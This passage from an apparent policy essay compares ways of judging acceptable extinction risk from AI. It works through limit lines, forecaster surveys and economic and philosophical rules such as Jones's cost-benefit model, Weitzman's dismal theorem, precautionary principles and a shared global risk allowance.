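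The $67.9 billion figure doesn't translate into deaths either. A year of phishing might kill nobody, even though $67.9 billion is equivalent to 6,790 deaths at $10 million per death, the rate implied by several of Wisakanto and colleagues' severity bands.

### Models of biological attacks

A biological model would be more useful for an F-N curve, because it would count deaths directly. Anterola and colleagues set one up with the same structure: the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the deaths if it does. They assigned no values to the number of attempts or the deaths, and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a numerical threshold.

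This is difficult partly because an attacker must complete several stages, and researchers have mostly tested whether AI helps with the early ones, which depend on information. The later stages require more practical skill and present more physical obstacles, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with them. Anterola and colleagues note that even a large improvement in the early stages may not substantially raise the chance of success if the later stages remain very difficult.

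This is reassuring in absolute terms, but less so on a logarithmic chart. If AI makes one stage ten times more likely to succeed and nothing else changes, the whole attack becomes ten times more likely, however hard the other stages are. For a hazard that would kill a million people, a rise from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million a year would move it from the extended British line to ten times above it.

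*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a score for biological misuse that is meant to resemble expected casualties per incident, and a cumulative version meant to resemble expected casualties over a period such as a year. Both are closer to the right unit, but they are still averages.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasting surveys skip the calculation and ask people for a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Among other questions, it asked how likely AI was to cause two outcomes by 2100. The yearly figures here are new conversions over 78 years:

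| Group, median answer | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13%, or 1 in 3,600 a year | 0.38%, or 1 in 20,500 a year |
| AI experts | 12%, or 1 in 610 a year | 3%, or 1 in 2,600 a year |

The experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap.

Each row gives two points on a chart of frequency against deaths, at roughly 800 million and 8 billion deaths, so the table is the closest thing here to an F-N curve for AI. The tail exponent between the points is about 0.75 for superforecasters and 0.62 for experts, so both curves are flatter than the British limit line. But these slopes are based on people's opinions, and two points can't show whether the curve follows a power law.

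In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 14.4 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. People could survive a loss of power, so these answers don't correspond to a number of deaths.

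Both surveys are older than the models that completed the simulated network attack, and their participants may have changed their minds since.

### One per cent in a century

To see what an extended limit line would make of such figures, take an assumed 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction within a century. That is about 1 in 10,000 a year. At 8 billion deaths, the extended British line allows 1 in 800 billion, so the risk is roughly 80 million times too high. The table adds other estimates, along with the much laxer limit that combines the allowances of 120,000 hypothetical chemical plants:

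| Chance of extinction from AI | Per year | Compared with the line for one site | Compared with the line for 120,000 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in a century | 1 in 950 | 840 million times above | 7,000 times above |
| AI experts' median | 1 in 2,600 | 310 million times above | 2,600 times above |
| 1% in a century | 1 in 10,000 | 80 million times above | 670 times above |
| Superforecasters' median | 1 in 20,500 | 39 million times above | 330 times above |
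| 1 in a million in a century | 1 in 100 million | 8,000 times above | 15 times below |
| 1 in 8 billion in a century | 1 in 800 billion | At the limit | 120,000 times below |

The estimate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 1 in 8 billion per century to meet the line for one site. Even if 1 per cent were a million times too high, the risk from AI would still be 80 times above that line.

AI fails whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent or 1 in a million. This makes the verdict hard to overturn, but it also makes it of very little use to an official, because a government would respond to those two risks very differently. A developer could also never show that it had reduced the chance of extinction to 1 in 8 billion, because the chance of a flaw in its safety argument would be far larger.

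Limits on individual risk distinguish between these estimates better. A risk of 1% over a century is almost exactly HSE's limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year. The superforecasters' median is about half this limit and the AI experts' median is nearly four times the limit, so whether the risk exceeds it depends on which group is right.

### Damning or useless?

On one reading of these numbers, current practice is already unacceptable. Even the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament put the risk hundreds of times above the least strict of the extended lines. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, a plausible route to enormous harm matters more than a precise probability, since even chances far below 1 per cent can mean many expected deaths. Developers have rarely stated what chance they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*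 (2025) scored one developer 0 per cent on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, because its thresholds included no probabilities.

The other reading is that the numbers are too weak to base regulation on. A survey median summarizes opinions rather than measuring the risk, and nobody can check a forecast about extinction against past results. Koessler and colleagues advised against making decisions on such estimates alone, but would give them more weight if the methods improved. Ziosi and colleagues add that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

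The first reading seems right about the overall danger. Calling it negligible would require good evidence that the forecasts are too high by a factor of thousands or more, and the models of misuse don't provide it. But the second reading is right about individual companies, because the forecasts cover every AI system that anyone might build this century and don't show how much of the risk comes from one company's next model. If a regulator ordered that company to cut its share from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in a million, no existing test could show whether it had complied.

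## What rules could replace an extended limit line?

AI fails an extended limit line whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent a century or 1 in a million, and the line does not account for the technology's possible benefits. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed rules that avoid one or both of these problems. To compare them, consider a hypothetical technology. Each year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption by 1 per cent but carries a probability p of killing all 8 billion people. Estimates of p range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, so expected deaths are between 80,000 and 80 million a year. Even the lowest estimate is 8 million times the limit set by the extended British line.

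### Weighing growth against extinction

Cost-benefit analysis converts deaths and benefits into one unit and compares them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, did this for AI. In his simplest model, a risky technology is worth using for another year if

p × v < g

where g is the growth it adds and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by typical estimates, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Population size and the discount rate drop out, because they affect the gain and the loss equally. For the invented technology, g is 1 per cent, so p must be below 1 in 600 a year.

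As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises and the condition becomes harder to meet. Jones describes how fast this happens with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. His example is an AI that produces growth of 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing extinction, a figure he made up. Society should stop using it when v reaches 10:

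| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk p is 2 per cent instead, p × v is already 12 per cent at the start, so society should never use the AI. With γ at 1, doubling p lowers the accepted risk from 33 per cent to zero.

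Jones used his second model to ask what risk of extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. The model assumes that the risk occurs only once, when people adopt AI, and that growth is 2 per cent if they refuse. With γ at 2, welfare has a ceiling. If a year of life is worth 6 units today, a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7, which would justify a risk of 1 in 7. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent. It falls to 2.6 per cent with γ at 3. With γ at 1 there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing.

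Longer lives change the answer far more than wealth does. Suppose AI halved the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With Jones's discount rate, the future would then be worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Jones (2025) explains this in a set of slides by noting that each person dies from either cancer or AI.

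If AI brings only wealth, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk, because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, discounting less raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because so many future people would benefit. This result is odd, since concern for the future leads to accepting a 90 per cent chance that there will be no future. It arises partly because a lower death rate makes the population in this model grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, Jones found that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

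Jones points out that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both. The model therefore measures only individual risk. Jones accepts that people who see the two cases differently might want stricter limits.

The model also considers only whether to use AI or refuse it, although society could pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, this reasoning justified spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing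 the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also found that large spending was justified. In their model, society may prefer not to develop the most advanced AI if it cannot eliminate the extinction risk, unless welfare has no upper limit.

For the invented technology, the limit of 1 in 600 falls inside the range of estimates, so an official has to decide how to average them. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average p is about 1 in 690 and the technology narrowly passes. If p is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of the range, the average is about 1 in 200, three times the limit, and the technology fails. In both cases the average comes mostly from the highest estimates, so the decision depends on how much the official trusts the most pessimistic experts.

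### When the worst cases dominate the sum

Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this kind of calculation can break down. Researchers with a limited number of observations can't rule out that outcomes vary much more widely than they estimate. Allowing for that possibility gives the distribution a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. In Weitzman's model, the harm from lost consumption grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected harm has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

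To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed a level of consumption below which people die. That level depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own end. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, and the chance of a catastrophe that ends life is 1 in 200, people should be willing to give up 83 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If civilisation is worth only 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly what estimates for a single life imply, the figure falls to 33 per cent. Weitzman thought nobody knew the right value for a whole civilisation.

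With the invented technology, the formula gives anything from 0.1 to 91 per cent of a year's consumption as the amount worth giving up to avoid one year's risk. To use this result, an official would have to know both p and the value of civilisation.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem requires special assumptions, including a sufficiently fat tail and harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued consumption this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10⁻²⁰. Nordhaus also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best.

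These are good objections to the claim that expected harm is infinite. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem. The practical point still holds, because a very large finite loss can also dominate the calculation. We can't use records of past economic disasters to estimate how fat the tail is for a disaster that nobody survives.

Weitzman's climate example is weaker than it was in 2009. He assumed a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C of warming within about two centuries, although he called such estimates unbelievably crude. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C, which makes the most catastrophic scenarios less likely. Better science can therefore lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes,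 at least for hazards that researchers can study without triggering them.

### Counting extinction as a different kind of loss

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth might remain habitable for another billion years.

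A limit line hardly distinguishes between a war that kills everyone and one that kills 99 per cent of people. The limit for the first is only 1 per cent stricter on the extended British line and 2 per cent stricter on the Dutch line. Anyone who agrees with Parfit therefore needs a separate rule for extinction.

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2013 that, as a rule of thumb, people trying to benefit humanity as a whole should choose whatever gives the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He counted future lives much as Kent did, but assumed a smaller population, and estimated that 10¹⁶ lives were at stake. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives.

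Under Bostrom's rule, a 1 per cent rise in consumption counts for almost nothing, so the official has to know whether the technology raises or lowers the total risk from all causes. If other dangers carry an extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 a year and the technology would remove them, the official should approve it when p is below 1 in 5,000, a figure that is also inside the range of estimates. If the technology doesn't protect against any other danger, the official should reject it at any value of p.

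In 2009 Bruce Tonn, an American policy researcher, argued that people alive today must treat later generations fairly, let them continue humanity's unfinished work, and keep their options open. From these duties he derived a limit on extinction risk of about 10⁻²⁰ a year. That is a billion times stricter than the limit of about 1 in 100 billion a year needed to give humanity a 99 per cent chance of lasting another billion years.

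The invented technology exceeds Tonn's limit by a factor of at least 10¹⁵, so it fails despite the uncertainty about p. But the asteroid test assumed that asteroids and comets pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a billion, which would already exceed the limit by a factor of 100 billion. A limit this strict is useful for stating how much the future matters, but a regulator can't use it to choose between technologies.

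According to the same review of extinction, some critics object that the emphasis on people who don't exist yet draws attention away from catastrophes that already affect living people, especially marginalised and indigenous groups. Others fear that governments could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian rule.

Counting only living people doesn't always lead to caution, though. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumed this view for the sake of argument. He compared developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even high probabilities of catastrophe were often worth accepting. The reasoning is similar to that behind Jones's result on longer lives. If someone expects to live another 40 years without the technology and 400 with it, using it raises their life expectancy as long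 as the chance of immediate death is below 90 per cent.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead*, calling arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told other critics that he did not consider the paper's moral view correct, only a possible component of a more plausible one. His conclusion also depends heavily on the promise of much longer lives. The invented technology offers only consumption, so an official who counted only living people would return to Jones's limit of 1 in 600.

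Another objection is that vast numbers of future lives let tiny probabilities override everything else. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction would be worth a million lives, and an official should choose it over a vaccine certain to save 900,000. Nobody could check a probability that small, so the money might go to whoever told the most impressive story. This is a good reason not to apply Bostrom's rule mechanically. The objection doesn't apply to the invented technology, however, because even the lowest estimate of p is ten times the individual risk that HSE considers very low.

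### Avoiding the worst case

A precautionary rule needs less information about p. Cass Sunstein has long criticised the broadest version, which requires regulators to act against any possible harm, because refusing a technology can also cause harm. In 2006 he proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. Under it, regulators should consider the expected harm of even very unlikely catastrophes and pay extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may try to eliminate the worst case, provided the cost is reasonable and they don't create an equally bad danger.

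The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, described when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Decision-makers must have little reliable information about probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what they could secure anyway. The options they reject must have realistic outcomes that nobody could accept.

The invented technology meets some of these conditions. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 or more makes it a realistic one. A thousandfold range is poor information, but it isn't total ignorance. The condition about gains is the most doubtful. With γ at 2, no amount of wealth could raise an average American's welfare by more than a sixth, but someone too poor to feed a family would care a great deal about extra consumption.

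Taken literally, the rule also ignores known probabilities. Matthew Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007) gives the example of a choice between a 1 per cent and a 51 per cent chance of dying young from a painful disease. The rule ranks these options equally because they have the same worst case. It would also rank accepting and rejecting the invented technology equally if humanity had any chance of dying out without it. Sunstein's version avoids this by considering expected harm first and using the worst case only when probabilities are unavailable.

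Sven Ove Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) defends a more modest form of precaution. Scientists should demand strong proof before adding a claim to the textbooks, but a regulator may have good reason to act on weaker evidence. If there are serious but incomplete signs that a chemical is dangerous, officials can restrict it before the danger is established. They could likewise act on a credible estimate that p is 1 in 100 before anyone had shown it to be correct.

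Under Sunstein's or Gardiner's approach, an official who considered the probabilities unusable would probably refuse the technology. The official would need to know only that extinction was a realistic outcome, that society could bear the losses from refusing, and that the alternative was not equally dangerous. The factor of 1,000 would not prevent a decision, but the decision would be the same for a p of 1 in 100,000 as for 1 in 100, much as it is under an extended limit line.

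### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many regulators ignore outcomes below some probability. Adler, a law professor, calls any such threshold a "de minimis" test, and a frequency floor is one example. American engineers design many levees for the flood expected once in 100 years, and the Environmental Protection Agency uses a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million as a threshold in several of its rules.

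Adler found no good moral argument for these thresholds if officials were perfectly rational. In an expected-welfare calculation, an outcome counts for less as its probability falls, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. Rights-based theories don't support a threshold either. Adler imagines someone who, for fun, exposes another person to a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off and kills the victim, the low probability hardly excuses the act.

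Officials have limited time and cannot consider every possible outcome, so a threshold may be justified as a shortcut. But nobody has a reliable method for choosing good shortcuts. Working out exactly how much accuracy a threshold loses would take more effort than the full calculation it was meant to replace. Adler also warns that the outcomes an official ignores may add up to something substantial.

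Exempting small risks one at a time can leave a large global risk unregulated. Suppose regulators ignore any source with less than a 1 in a million yearly chance of causing extinction. If 500 sources each have a 1 in 2 million chance, all of them are exempt, yet together they carry a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,000, or 2 million expected deaths a year. Adding up the risks before applying the threshold, as Hong Kong's assessors must, would solve this problem if someone had a list of all the sources.

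The shape of the F-N curve creates another difficulty. Nordhaus suggests a practical check, which he illustrates with earthquakes. An analyst works out the best building code while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeats this with cutoffs of once in 1,000 years, 10,000 years, and so on. If the best code soon stops changing, the analyst can safely ignore even rarer earthquakes.

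Pandemics may fail this check. With the tail exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated, an epidemic ten times rarer kills about 41 times as many people. Each tenfold reduction in the floor therefore adds about four times as many expected deaths as the previous one, until death tolls approach the whole population. A frequency floor would then exclude most of the expected deaths rather than a negligible remainder.

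For the invented technology, a floor of 1 in a million a year has no effect, because every estimate of p is higher, but a floor of 1 in 10,000 falls within the range of estimates. If p were 1 in 11,000, officials would ignore about 730,000 expected deaths a year, while at 1 in 9,000 they would have to count every expected death. Developers would have a strong reason to argue for an estimate just below the floor, and the range is so wide that nobody could prove them wrong.

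### The consent of those at risk

Hansson objects to judging a risk only by multiplying the harm by its probability. A calculation of expected deaths leaves out who takes or runs a risk and who imposes it on whom. For example, it doesn't distinguish between risking your own life to make a fortune and risking someone else's.

Hansson also rejects the idea that a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits exceed the total harm. In his example, a polluting factory benefits Sweden as a whole, but its neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive only a small share of the money. Hansson thinks each person has a right not to be exposed to such risks by others, and that others should override this right only when exposure is in the person's own interest, except in unusual cases. Showing that a risk is acceptable in general is therefore not enough to justify exposing a particular person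 to it.

This objection applies to nearly every rule considered so far, and to F-N limits, because an F-N chart doesn't show who benefits. It matters especially for AI, because a few countries develop the technology but people in every country bear the risk. Those who never receive the extra 1 per cent of consumption have no reason to accept any value of p.

Even if everyone received the full benefit, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives someone who consumes half the American average a limit of 1 in 250 a year, because extra money is worth more to that person. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 1 in 1,300. If p were 1 in 600, the poorer person would want the technology and the richer one would not.

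A rule that required everyone's consent would give each of 8 billion people a veto, so it would reject the invented technology whatever the value of p. Children and future generations couldn't be asked. A workable version would have to rely on elected governments, perhaps through a treaty, but a majority in each country could still impose the risk on a minority. Many ordinary activities also impose risks without consent. Adler points out that driving to work exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death.

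One compromise, which Adler takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, treats every imposed risk as an infringement of someone's rights but allows it when the benefits are much larger than the expected harm. Adler's example is a factory that saves $70 million a year with a process expected to kill 10 people. At $6 million per life, the harm is $60 million, so the process passes an ordinary cost-benefit test but fails if the benefits must be several times the harm. Requiring a factor of ten would lower Jones's limit for the invented technology from 1 in 600 to 1 in 6,000. An official would still need a better estimate of p, but fewer of its possible values would pass.

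### Special review

A government could also refer such cases to a special review, as the US Army Corps does for its most dangerous dams and Hong Kong's engineers do in their scrutiny zone for landslides. Hansson would prefer a political process of this sort to a decision by experts alone. He argues that experts should investigate the facts and the options, and elected representatives should weigh them against values that nobody can quantify. He also says that experts are sometimes wrong, and that the chance of such an error may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else.

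The main advantage of a review is that it can end in something other than yes or no. Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The technology fails Jones's test because the average is 1 in 200. If five years of research could show which figure was right, there would be an even chance that the technology would then pass the test and could go ahead. Waiting would mean five years without the extra growth.

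Waiting has other drawbacks. Weitzman noted that greenhouse gases keep building up while scientists learn more about the climate. Researchers might have to build some dangerous technologies to study them, so the research would carry part of the risk. If reviewers could not narrow the range, they would eventually face the same decision with the same information, and would have to use one of the other rules or their own judgement.

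### One allowance for every source

A developer could pass Jones's test even if its industry as a whole fails it. Suppose ten companies offer nearly the same technology, each with a separate extinction risk of 1 in 700 a year. Each company passes on its own, because the benefit is 1 per cent and the cost is about 0.9 per cent. Together, the ten companies create a risk of about 1 in 70, but the benefit does not grow tenfold, so the combined cost is more than eight times the benefit.

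A shared allowance would instead limit the total risk from all technologies. Governments might agree, for example, that this total may not exceed a 1 per cent chance of extinction over 1,000 years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. The invented technology would use all of each year's allowance at the lowest estimate of p, and the full 1,000 years' allowance in a single year at the highest.

The allowance could also give developers a reason to reduce the uncertainty. If regulators counted each project against the allowance at the highest credible estimate of its risk, the invented technology would be ruled out at first. A developer who could show that p was no higher than 1 in a million would need only a tenth of the yearly allowance, and other projects could use the rest. The regulators would need independent assessors, since every developer would benefit from a low estimate.

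Hansson's criticism of uniform standards is a problem for this approach. He calls regulating every sector by one calculation a "technocratic dream", because traffic safety also involves town planning and workplace safety also involves labour law. A laboratory that might prevent the next pandemic would compete for the same allowance as a company that sells chatbots, and governments would have to compare more than their risks. But every extinction risk threatens the same people, so the case for adding these risks together is much stronger than the case for adding road accidents to factory injuries.

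Governments would still have to choose the total and divide it. A country outside the agreement could use up the whole allowance, and the others could then stay within the limit only by giving up their own projects or persuading that country to join.
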